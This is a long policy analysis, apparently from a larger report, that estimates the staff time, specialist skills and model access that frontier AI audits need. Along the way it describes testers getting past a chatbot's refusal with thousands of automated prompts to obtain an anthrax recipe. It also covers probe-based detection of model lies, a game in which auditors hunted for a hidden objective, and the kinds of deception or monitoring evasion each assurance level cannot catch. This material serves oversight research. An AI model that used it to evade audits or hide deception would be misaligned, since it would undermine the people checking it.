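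The guidance does indicate which kinds of work take a lot of time or resources. The Forum says that rerunning all of a developer's tests to confirm the results demands "substantial time and computational resources", and that assessors more commonly rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. It describes in similar terms both manual attempts to break a model's safeguards and open-ended assessments in which the assessor chooses the methods, particularly if the assessor has to develop new techniques. Reviewing the developer's overall safety argument involves no hands-on testing, but it works best with enough time for thorough analysis and several rounds of discussion.

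Two assessments of the same model can therefore differ greatly in effort and both follow the guidance. For a model far from any danger threshold, the Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough, which might mean repeating a handful of tests. For a model near or past a threshold, it suggests that independent testing might be worth adding. Planners need to know how many models will fall into each group, so an average over the two would be of little use to them.

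The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring some developers to have outside evaluations. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The final version kept independent external evaluation mandatory despite earlier discussions about removing the requirement, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

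The recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* discuss time only in general terms. Developers who sign recognise that assessing and reducing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", and that the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. The chapter distinguishes light checks, such as automated tests at set points in development, from a full risk assessment. Light checks don't have to meet the evaluation standards in its Appendix 3, so someone planning an outside evaluator's time and resources should work from the appendix rather than the recitals.

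The chapter also requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before that date and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. These two periods govern when the developer finishes a document, so an evaluator could still receive the model late. To protect the evaluator's time, a rule would have to set either the start and end of testing or the number of days between them. It would also have to specify what the evaluator receives on the first day. At OpenAI, METR got the full message logs at the end of a two-day visit, so it could not use most of the visit to analyse them.

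The chapter lets developers reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so the hours recorded for a later model can be low because most of the work was done the year before.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki summarises two exemptions from outside evaluation. A developer may skip the evaluation by demonstrating that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or that it was unable to appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Under the second exemption, a shortage of evaluators can mean that no staff time is spent on an outside evaluation, even for a model that needs one.

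## Which specialists does an audit need, and how many are available?

An audit needs people with different skills, but the estimates so far treat all auditors as interchangeable. Someone who can break into a company's network usually can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) write in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that an AI auditor has to know audit theory, the client's industry, information technology, AI in particular, and the relevant ethics and law. They conclude that one person is unlikely to know all of this, so teams will do the work, and cost will limit their size. They mostly had in mind systems that classify and predict, such as recruitment software. Audits of frontier models also require knowledge of weapons and hacking.

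### Which skills each task takes

Stein and colleagues name typical specialists for each part of an audit. The last column gives the person-months from their worksheet for the high-criticality scenario.

| Part of the audit | Typical specialists | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Compliance auditors | 1.2–8.8 |
| Security | Security professionals | 3.5–9 |
| Benchmarks | Machine-learning engineers | 0.7–1.8 |
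| Adversarial tests (expert red-teaming and propensity tests) | Experts in biology, chemistry or hacking, with machine-learning experts | 20–200 |
| Studies of use and of social effects | Social scientists | 20–200 |

Stein and colleagues based their list of specialists on input from practitioners, and each entry is only an example. They did not compare the results of audits by differently composed teams. The list has no separate entry for data work, which they class as governance. But checking training data for bias is statistical work, and many compliance auditors would need a data scientist's help with it.

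The worksheet's ranges for social scientists are as high as those for weapons specialists. A team of engineers and biologists would therefore leave almost half of the model evaluation work undone.

Stein and colleagues use market pay to gauge how rare a skill is. In their 2024 figures, a deep-learning engineer earned about $150,000 to $182,000 a year, a cybersecurity analyst about $120,000, and a financial accountant $85,000 to $95,000. These figures suggest that compliance auditors are plentiful and engineers are scarce. But pay is a poor guide to the supply of biosecurity experts, because it also depends on how many employers compete for a skill. A microbiologist with rare knowledge of dangerous pathogens may earn an ordinary university salary.

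### Why headcount alone misleads

Ten engineers cannot replace one biosecurity expert with a security clearance. Suppose a testing body employs exactly these eleven people, and each works 44 weeks a year. One audit takes ten weeks of engineering and four weeks of the expert's time, or 14 person-weeks in total. For each skill, the number of audits the staff can cover in a year is

people × 44 ÷ weeks of that skill per audit,

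and the body can complete only as many audits as its scarcest skill allows.

| Staff | Audits a year, judging by headcount | Audits the engineers can cover | Audits the biosecurity experts can cover | Audits completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 engineers, 1 expert | 34 | 44 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 engineers, 1 expert | 66 | 88 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 engineers, 2 experts | 37 | 44 | 22 | 22 |

Hiring one more biosecurity expert would add eleven audits a year, but hiring ten more engineers would add none, because the original engineers spend only a quarter of their time on audits. Each audit takes four weeks because the expert needs that long for her part, even though dividing the 14 person-weeks of work evenly among all eleven people would give less than a week and a half. With only one expert, a developer has to wait an extra four weeks if another finishes a model in the same week, and no audits can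 be done if she resigns.

Engineers can do some of the expert's work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. Engineers can get past a refusal this way, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the recipe would work.

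Suppose automation of this kind halves the expert's time on each audit to two weeks but doubles the engineering time to twenty person-weeks. The original eleven people can then complete 22 audits a year instead of 11, even though each audit takes 22 person-weeks instead of 14. An audit body that minimised person-weeks per audit would reject this change and complete half as many audits as it could.

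### Who could supply the skills

Few organisations employ all of these specialists. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm as candidates to review companies' compliance with their safety frameworks. The Big Four are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Kind of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling of sensitive information |
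|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not the results of a trial. They also apply to compliance reviews, which involve more document reading and less model testing than a full audit.

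Only the evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, have a high rating for AI expertise. AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, have a middle rating because they mostly examine products built on a model rather than the model itself. A team with strong AI expertise must therefore include an evaluation firm, and Homewood and colleagues describe the capacity of these firms as limited. Like the biosecurity expert in the example, evaluation firms limit the number of audits, so adding accountants and lawyers would not increase it.

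Homewood and colleagues suggest using a Big Four firm alone for a minimal review, with an evaluation firm for a more ambitious one, and with subject experts for a comprehensive one. But the Big Four might not take the work. They may not have experienced partners available for AI, and they may see the market as too small or too risky for their reputation.

A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm together would rate high on all five criteria if the pair received the better of the two firms' ratings on each. That method makes sense for expertise, because one partner can make up for what the other doesn't know, but sensitive information is only as safe as the least secure firm that holds it. The pair would deserve a high rating for protecting that information only if the evaluators worked inside the accountants' secure systems or saw less of the sensitive material.

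### How many people there are

The UK's AI Security Institute lists "100+ technical staff" on its website, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams, but the New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026. These figures don't fit together well, so they can't be used to calculate the share of staff who are technical. The institute is still large for this field. In a job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, with a deadline in August 2026, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks.

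The institute's staff cannot all be counted as auditors, because they also do research, for example on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, and help the national security agencies prepare for new threats. They can test models thoroughly, but they could not carry out a full audit of a company, because the institute has no regulatory power and does not receive information about how developers train their leading models.

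The share of staff who test models greatly affects capacity. If 50 out of 100 people tested models, they would have 600 person-months a year. On the worksheet's high-criticality estimates, that is enough for one to twelve complete model evaluations, if the 50 people have the right mix of skills.

Budgets are a poor guide to staffing. The New York Times reports that the British government has backed the institute with £360 million, but doesn't say over how many years. Staff other than senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year. A hundred people at that maximum would cost £14.5 million a year in salaries, so £360 million would pay them for almost 25 years. Either the budget covers many years or most of it goes on other things, such as computing.

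The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026. If it paid everyone the British maximum salary of about $195,000, its whole budget would cover 51 people, with nothing left for computing.

Private evaluators work in small teams too, such as the three people in METR's investigation at OpenAI. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that demand for such people is growing faster than public bodies are hiring, and that these bodies' safety headcount is not keeping pace with private AI research and development.

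### What shrinks the pool

AI companies pay far more than public bodies. Many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times. The institute pays at most $195,000, which is more than a typical deep-learning engineer earned in the 2024 figures, so it can probably hire people to run benchmarks. People who have trained frontier models would be the most useful for examining a model's internals, but the institute can't match the offers they get from companies. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

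Security clearance requirements also exclude some specialists. Stein and colleagues mention clearance as a possible requirement for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, because the results can reveal ways to misuse them. GovInsider reports that the UK's clearance process is long and can prevent experts who haven't lived in the country for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. A clearance rule therefore shrinks the pool of specialists most for the audits that need the rarest skills.

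Rules that protect auditors' independence shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar only the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the audited company, and would require the rest of the team to disclose their shares.

Selling a stake at short notice can be difficult, since many of these companies are not publicly traded. It can also mean giving up gains so large that few experts would accept the loss on top of a pay cut. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times wrote in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At those values, a $100,000 stake would have grown to $22.5 million, before any dilution by new shares.

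A rule about shares in the audited company also fails to cover auditors with shares in a rival developer, who could gain from a harsh verdict. Excluding them too would be safer, but it would bar anyone with shares in one large developer from auditing any of its competitors.

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, as in finance. The wait before joining an auditor keeps out people with fresh knowledge of the developer's systems, and the wait after leaving makes the job less attractive to engineers who plan to return to industry after two years.

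These rules exclude some of the same people. Suppose 20 experts have a rare skill, eight of them hold shares in the company under audit, and six left it recently. If holding shares and having left recently were unrelated, excluding both groups would leave about eight people. Given how these companies pay, it is more likely that all six recent leavers also hold shares, which would leave 12. A planner who applies each exclusion separately will underestimate the pool.

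Firms also face restrictions. In other industries, a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. If the twelve developers with published safety frameworks were the only clients, a few specialist firms could all comply only if most developers hired several of them at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

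Homewood and colleagues advise developers to choose reviewers who don't sell them other services, such as model evaluations. A firm that hopes to sell more evaluations has a reason to be lenient. But the evaluation firm that knows a developer's models best is often one that has already tested them for the developer.

### How to enlarge it, and at what cost

Subcontracting lets a lead auditor hire specialists for specific tasks while remaining responsible for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues propose using it to fill narrow technical roles with people who recently left a developer, when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many candidates. But the lead may be unable to check the work of a specialist with a conflict of interest, which would make the audit less independent. In the worst case, the lead is only a front for the subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues think that requiring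 lead auditors to sign their findings would help, as it has in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to be careful, though it doesn't provide the expertise needed to check the specialist's work.

A consortium, in which several organisations share the work, gives the team more skills, but Homewood and colleagues warn of higher set-up costs, confusion among the developer's staff about who does what, and unclear accountability. Someone also has to check every member for conflicts of interest. Working with a large firm that already has contracts with specialists would avoid some delay.

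Secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends staff, can quickly bring in knowledge of a particular system. Stein and colleagues raise the possibility of teams made up of government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer itself. The developer's staff know the system best, but they depend on the company for their pay and careers. They could reasonably explain how a model works and help connect the testing tools, as long as they have no part in deciding the audit's findings. Borrowing staff from a rival would avoid that dependence but expose the developer's trade secrets.

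All of these arrangements move existing specialists around, so they help only if someone has time to spare. In the example above, the engineers are free for three-quarters of the year and could work for other auditors, but the biosecurity expert is fully booked and couldn't take on more work under any contract. Stein and colleagues also suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts under agreements signed in advance. That would speed up appointments, but several bodies could still list the same person.

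Training can increase the number of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. They would offer extra training to graduate students, post-docs and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. Accreditation should make auditors better and more accountable, but making it compulsory before many people had qualified would reduce the supply at first. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let people without accreditation do limited technical work on audits. Using academics also risks conflicts of interest, because a graduate student who audits a developer this year may apply for a job there the next.

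## How much model access does an audit need, and can time or computing power replace it?

Even a team with all the right specialists can only examine what the developer lets it see. Stein and colleagues gave each task in their worksheet an access level:

| Task | Example of the work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and security audits | Reviewing procedures, penetration tests | None to the model |
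| Data audit | Checking training data for bias and private information | Outside-the-box |
| Documentation of the model | Recording how the developer trained and designed it | Outside-the-box |
| Benchmarks | Running fixed sets of questions | Black-box |
| Expert red-teaming | Weapons specialists question the model at length | Black-box or grey-box |
| Propensity tests | Tests for deception or self-replication | White-box |
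| Studies of use | Behavioural experiments, monitoring of users | Black-box, grey-box or white-box |
| Studies of effects on society | Pilot studies, simulations | Black-box or outside-the-box |

Only the propensity tests definitely need white-box access. If the lowest access level listed for each task is enough, an auditor with black-box access could do tasks that take 65–70% of the estimated staff time for model evaluation.

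That is probably too optimistic, because the worksheet doesn't describe what an auditor loses by accepting the lower level. With black-box access, she can recruit volunteers and watch them use a chatbot, but she can't see how millions of customers use it. Stein and colleagues think such studies might require anonymised usage data or data from trials with people. They also suggest that an auditor can develop tests on stand-ins, such as datasets similar to the real ones. She could then do much of the preparation before the developer gives her access, which matters if the testing window is short.

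### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues link access to the confidence that an audit should provide. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
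| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
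| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; weights; inspections of hardware and sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 she accepts most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself, but assumes that the areas she sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her. If a company has 40 internal systems, one of them is badly protected, and she inspects ten at random, she has a one in four chance of finding it. Spending longer on the same ten systems would not improve her odds.

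In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The worksheet calls for white-box access for propensity tests, one of its four largest tasks, but in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues auditors get that access only at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they would use some access to internals to investigate whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests, so they could do part of this work. A planner who budgets for the whole worksheet but negotiates only AAL-2 access may end up with staff who can't do all the propensity testing she hired them for.

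### What the levels might cost in staff time

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year.

To convert costs to person-months, we assume that a person-month costs $25,000, or $300,000 a year. That would cover a salary of about $166,000, the middle of the 2024 range for a deep-learning engineer, plus 80% for benefits, management, offices and travel. The table also shows results at $15,000, which covers only a salary of $180,000 a year, and at $50,000, or roughly $2,300 per working day, which an expensive consultancy might charge. The table uses $3 million for "several million".

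| Level | Cost | Person-months at $15,000 | At $25,000 | At $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 | 20–40 | 12–24 | 6–12 |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | 67 or more | 40 or more | 20 or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | $3 million a year | 200 a year | 120 a year | 60 a year |

These person-month figures are upper limits, because the calculation sets aside no money for computing. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, free computing credits alone came to about $400,000, more than the low estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

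The durations also suggest that staff don't account for the whole cost. Completing twelve person-months of work in three weeks would take 17 people, but Brundage and colleagues expect a single evaluation organisation or a small team to do an AAL-1 audit. Four people could do it in three months. So either the cheapest audits last longer than three weeks, or much of the $300,000 goes on other things.

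At $25,000 per person-month, the worksheet's full audit of 54 to 456 person-months would cost $1.35 million to $11.4 million. The low end is close to the estimate for AAL-2, but this is weak evidence for either estimate, because both are judgements and the AAL-2 figure has no upper limit. Brundage and colleagues think that automation could reduce costs, but that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

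### An experiment that varied access, data and compute

If a developer refuses deeper access, an auditor might hope to make up for it with more tests or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues studied this trade-off in November 2026 by simulating audits. In place of human auditors they trained small neural networks, called probes, to answer an audit question about another model. They varied three resources together:

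- Access is how much of the audited model the probe sees. It starts with the output, then adds the numerical scores behind the output, then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.
- Data is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times, using eight redraws of the data (and, in two of the tasks, of the audited models) with eight random starting points for each. They then scored it on cases it hadn't seen. A level curve connects all the combinations with the same score, like a contour line on a map. If one curve passes through both "little access, much data" and "more access, less data", an auditor can make up for having less access by using more data, without getting a worse result.

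They tried this on three audit tasks:

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
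| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Data and compute | Access | Access, mostly the first hidden layer |

#### Fairness

A fairness gap is the difference between the average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's average error in estimating this gap. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more model access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

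This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. Suppose she estimates the gap by comparing approval rates, with half of her *n* queries from each group. If about half the answers are approvals, the standard error of her estimate is roughly 1/√*n*. It falls from 0.5 with 4 queries to 0.1 with 100, and access to the hidden layers would not change the formula.

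#### Manipulated answers

In the manipulation task, the developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. For example, an auditor might ask whether a bank's model would lend to a particular applicant, and the bank might send back the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it treats better.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More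 data also helped, but only up to about 100 queries per model.

Access mattered this much partly because the researchers made the cheating hard to spot. They chose substitute inputs that were close to the real ones but got the opposite prediction, with about the same confidence. When they didn't match confidence, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, and a probe could detect the manipulation almost perfectly from the score alone. So the access an auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats, which she can't know when she negotiates the terms.

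#### Lies

For the lie task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies by language models. In each transcript, the user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions.

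The table shows the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four language models. Log-probabilities measure how much probability the model assigned to each word of its reply.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 300 | 560 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
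| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| The same plus six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

Access to one hidden layer made a large difference, and access to the other five made very little. More computing power hardly helped here. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 at any level of access, and a plain logistic regression did about as well as the best probe in almost every case.

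### Working out an exchange rate

The table can be used to work out how much data the log-probabilities are worth:

1. Choose the quality the audit needs, say an AUROC of about 0.85.
2. With the reply text alone, the probe reaches 0.850 with 1,800 transcripts.
3. With log-probabilities as well, it reaches 0.847 with 560 transcripts, which is practically the same.
4. The log-probabilities therefore save the auditor 1,240 transcripts, or about two-thirds of the data.

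This rate applies only near that level of quality, because a stricter standard takes more data to replace the missing access. At a lower AUROC of about 0.775, the probe needs 300 transcripts with text alone and 180 with log-probabilities, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3.2.

Replacing access to a hidden layer takes many more transcripts, and the number varies widely between models. The next table shows how many transcripts a probe needs with only text and log-probabilities to match its score with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

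| Model | Score with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | Transcripts needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | Just under 1,000 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | About 3,000 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | More than 3,000 (0.915 at 3,000) |
| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | More than 3,000 (0.884 at 3,000) |

An auditor without access to Mistral's hidden layer can compensate by using about ten times as much data, but for Qwen, even thirty times as much leaves a gap of 0.1. Goyal and colleagues therefore warn that an access requirement based on one model may be wrong for another.

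The limit might be less strict than it looks. The transcripts for each model cover only about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. By 3,000 transcripts, the probe's training data included every statement available for training, so the last transcripts added no new ones. Adding more new statements might have helped more.

If someone has to check by hand whether each reply is a lie, and each check takes five minutes, the 1,240 extra transcripts would take 103 hours, or 0.6 person-months. For Gemma, replacing access to the hidden layer would take 2,900 extra transcripts, or 1.4 person-months. Many auditors would gladly do this extra work if the alternative was months of negotiation with the developer's lawyers. If software can label the replies, the extra transcripts add almost no staff time.

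### How far the results apply

Goyal and colleagues did not measure anyone's working hours, so the conversion above depends entirely on the assumed five minutes. Two of their three tasks also involve classifiers that take only five numbers as input. The fairness result probably holds for larger models, because the argument about averages doesn't depend on size. It is less clear whether the manipulation result does. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with models that write text, where a developer has many more ways to substitute an answer.

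The probes were also poor stand-ins for people, because they received each reply as a compressed count of its words, without word order. In one transcript, a model claims that Bishkek is a type of cuisine. A human auditor with black-box access would know this is false or could look it up in seconds, but a probe given only word counts has to pick up on subtler patterns. For lies about checkable facts, the experiment therefore overstates how much a person gains from seeing inside the model. It is more relevant to lies that nobody can check from outside, such as a model's denial that it knows the answer to a question about weapons.

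The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on lies that included false denials of knowledge and deliberately wrong answers to questions from users with harmful aims. With all the access and data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often worsened the results, plausibly because the probes learned features specific to the lies they had trained on. Real auditors usually don't know in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide for them than 0.99.

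More access still helped detect some unfamiliar lies. Going from text alone to full access raised the AUROC for Qwen's false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87, but for Llama's only from 0.54 to 0.56.

"Compute" in this experiment means only the size of the probe. The finding that compute adds little to lie detection therefore doesn't apply to other ways an auditor can spend a large computing budget, such as running thousands of long tests or having AI agents read transcripts, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

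The probes also never had full white-box access. Their access included the hidden layers' outputs but did not allow retraining the model, altering its weights or inspecting its training data. Goyal and colleagues leave weights and training data to future work.

### Evidence from human auditors

Goyal and colleagues cite *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game where teams of human auditors searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access, the kind a paying customer has, did not.

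This result supports the case for deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of that access a planner should request. The successful team had both the weights and the training data. If the decisive clue was in the data, a developer could have shared the data without revealing the weights. The result also doesn't show how much extra time could make up for less access. The API team's failure shows only that it needed more time than it had, if it could have succeeded at all.

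Extra time can replace access only if the auditor's evidence contains some trace of what she is looking for. In the manipulation task, the probes given only yes-or-no predictions had no such trace, so they did no better with 1,400 queries than with one. In the lie task, the reply text contained a weak signal, and more data made it clearer. Before agreeing to work longer with less access, an auditor could check whether the evidence contains such a trace by planting a known problem in an open model and trying to find it with the access she has been offered.

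Deeper access may also help less than the game suggests. Goyal and colleagues mention another study in which probes for deception inside a model only slightly outperformed methods that relied on its text.

### The dispute over deeper access

The title of Casper, Ezell and colleagues' 2024 paper states their position: *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Goyal and colleagues describe two more moderate positions in the literature, that black-box access is a necessary minimum and that the right level of access depends on the research question. Their own results best fit the last position, since black-box access was nearly enough for measuring fairness but useless for detecting manipulation.

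Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the public product, because estimating the most harm a system could do requires testing versions without safety guardrails. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an outside tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. But an auditor can test an unfiltered version through an ordinary API without seeing the weights, and Brundage and colleagues include the ability to switch off filters even at AAL-1. Some of the most valuable access therefore takes the developer fairly little effort to provide.

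Other claims require more access. Brundage and colleagues say that for higher assurance, auditors are likely to need the model's weights, the activity of its hidden layers and the ability to retrain it.

Developers have good reasons to limit access, because deeper access can expose trade secrets and private data. Brundage and colleagues, who favour deep access, report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

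Limiting auditors to an API doesn't remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a copy that imitates it. These methods generally take many queries, so a developer that offers an auditor unlimited queries instead of access to the hidden layers may reveal more than it intends.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

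- Auditors work at the developer's offices or on devices that the developer issues and monitors.
- Confidentiality agreements make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies can punish them.
- "Clean teams" see the sensitive material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest, as in company mergers.
- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so that no one person sees everything.
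- Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, let auditors run tests while keeping both their questions and the developer's model private.

The enclaves are promising but unproven at full scale. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried them with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Most of these safeguards probably require extra staff time. Auditors who can read documents only on site have to travel, and they can't check a detail once they have left, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI. If each auditor sees only part of the company, someone has to combine their findings without having seen all the evidence, and may miss a danger that arises only when two parts of the system interact. Monitored devices create a different problem, because the monitoring would have to catch leaks without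 recording the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from observing the tests, since a developer who knows the questions can prepare its next model for them.

The lie detection experiment suggests that an auditor could manage with less access. For each reply, the probe received only a hidden layer's average activity over the words of the reply, compressed from several thousand numbers to 256. It still reached an AUROC of 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. A developer could calculate those 256 numbers itself and give them to the auditor without sharing the weights. The auditor would have to trust the calculation, which is acceptable at AAL-1 but not at the levels meant to rule out deception. Running the calculation in a secure enclave could reduce the need for trust, once enclaves can handle models as large as the developer's.

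When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. The auditor would report that she could not verify the claim and count the refusal against the company. This would give developers a reason to negotiate access and spare auditors months of black-box tests that could not have verified the claim.

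## What do audits in other industries suggest about time and headcount?

Regulators have audited aircraft and medical devices for decades, and their budgets show roughly how many people they employ to do it. Stein and colleagues used such figures for their top-down estimate, which has three steps:

1. Count the people at a US public body who audit an industry.
2. Divide by the industry's yearly US revenue in billions of dollars.
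3. Multiply by 25, because they put the US generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 1,822 audit staff for a market of $63 billion. That is 28.9 people per billion dollars, or 723 for an industry the size of AI. The Food and Drug Administration's centre for medical devices had 1,207 audit staff for a market of $184.6 billion. That is 6.5 people per billion dollars, or 163 for an industry the size of AI.

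| What the public body oversees | Audit staff | US revenue ($ billion) | Staff per $ billion | Scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.7 as printed, 100 from the inputs | 1,667 or 2,500 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.9 | 723 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.6 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.6 | 6.5 | 163 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 9.7 | 0.24 as printed, 0.82 from the inputs | 6 or 21 |
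| Credit ratings | 30 | 160.8 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Company accounts | 2 | 145 | 0.01 | Under 1 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US will need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains highly critical and concentrated in a few firms. Like their worksheet, this estimate counts only the people who collect and judge evidence, not those who develop audits.

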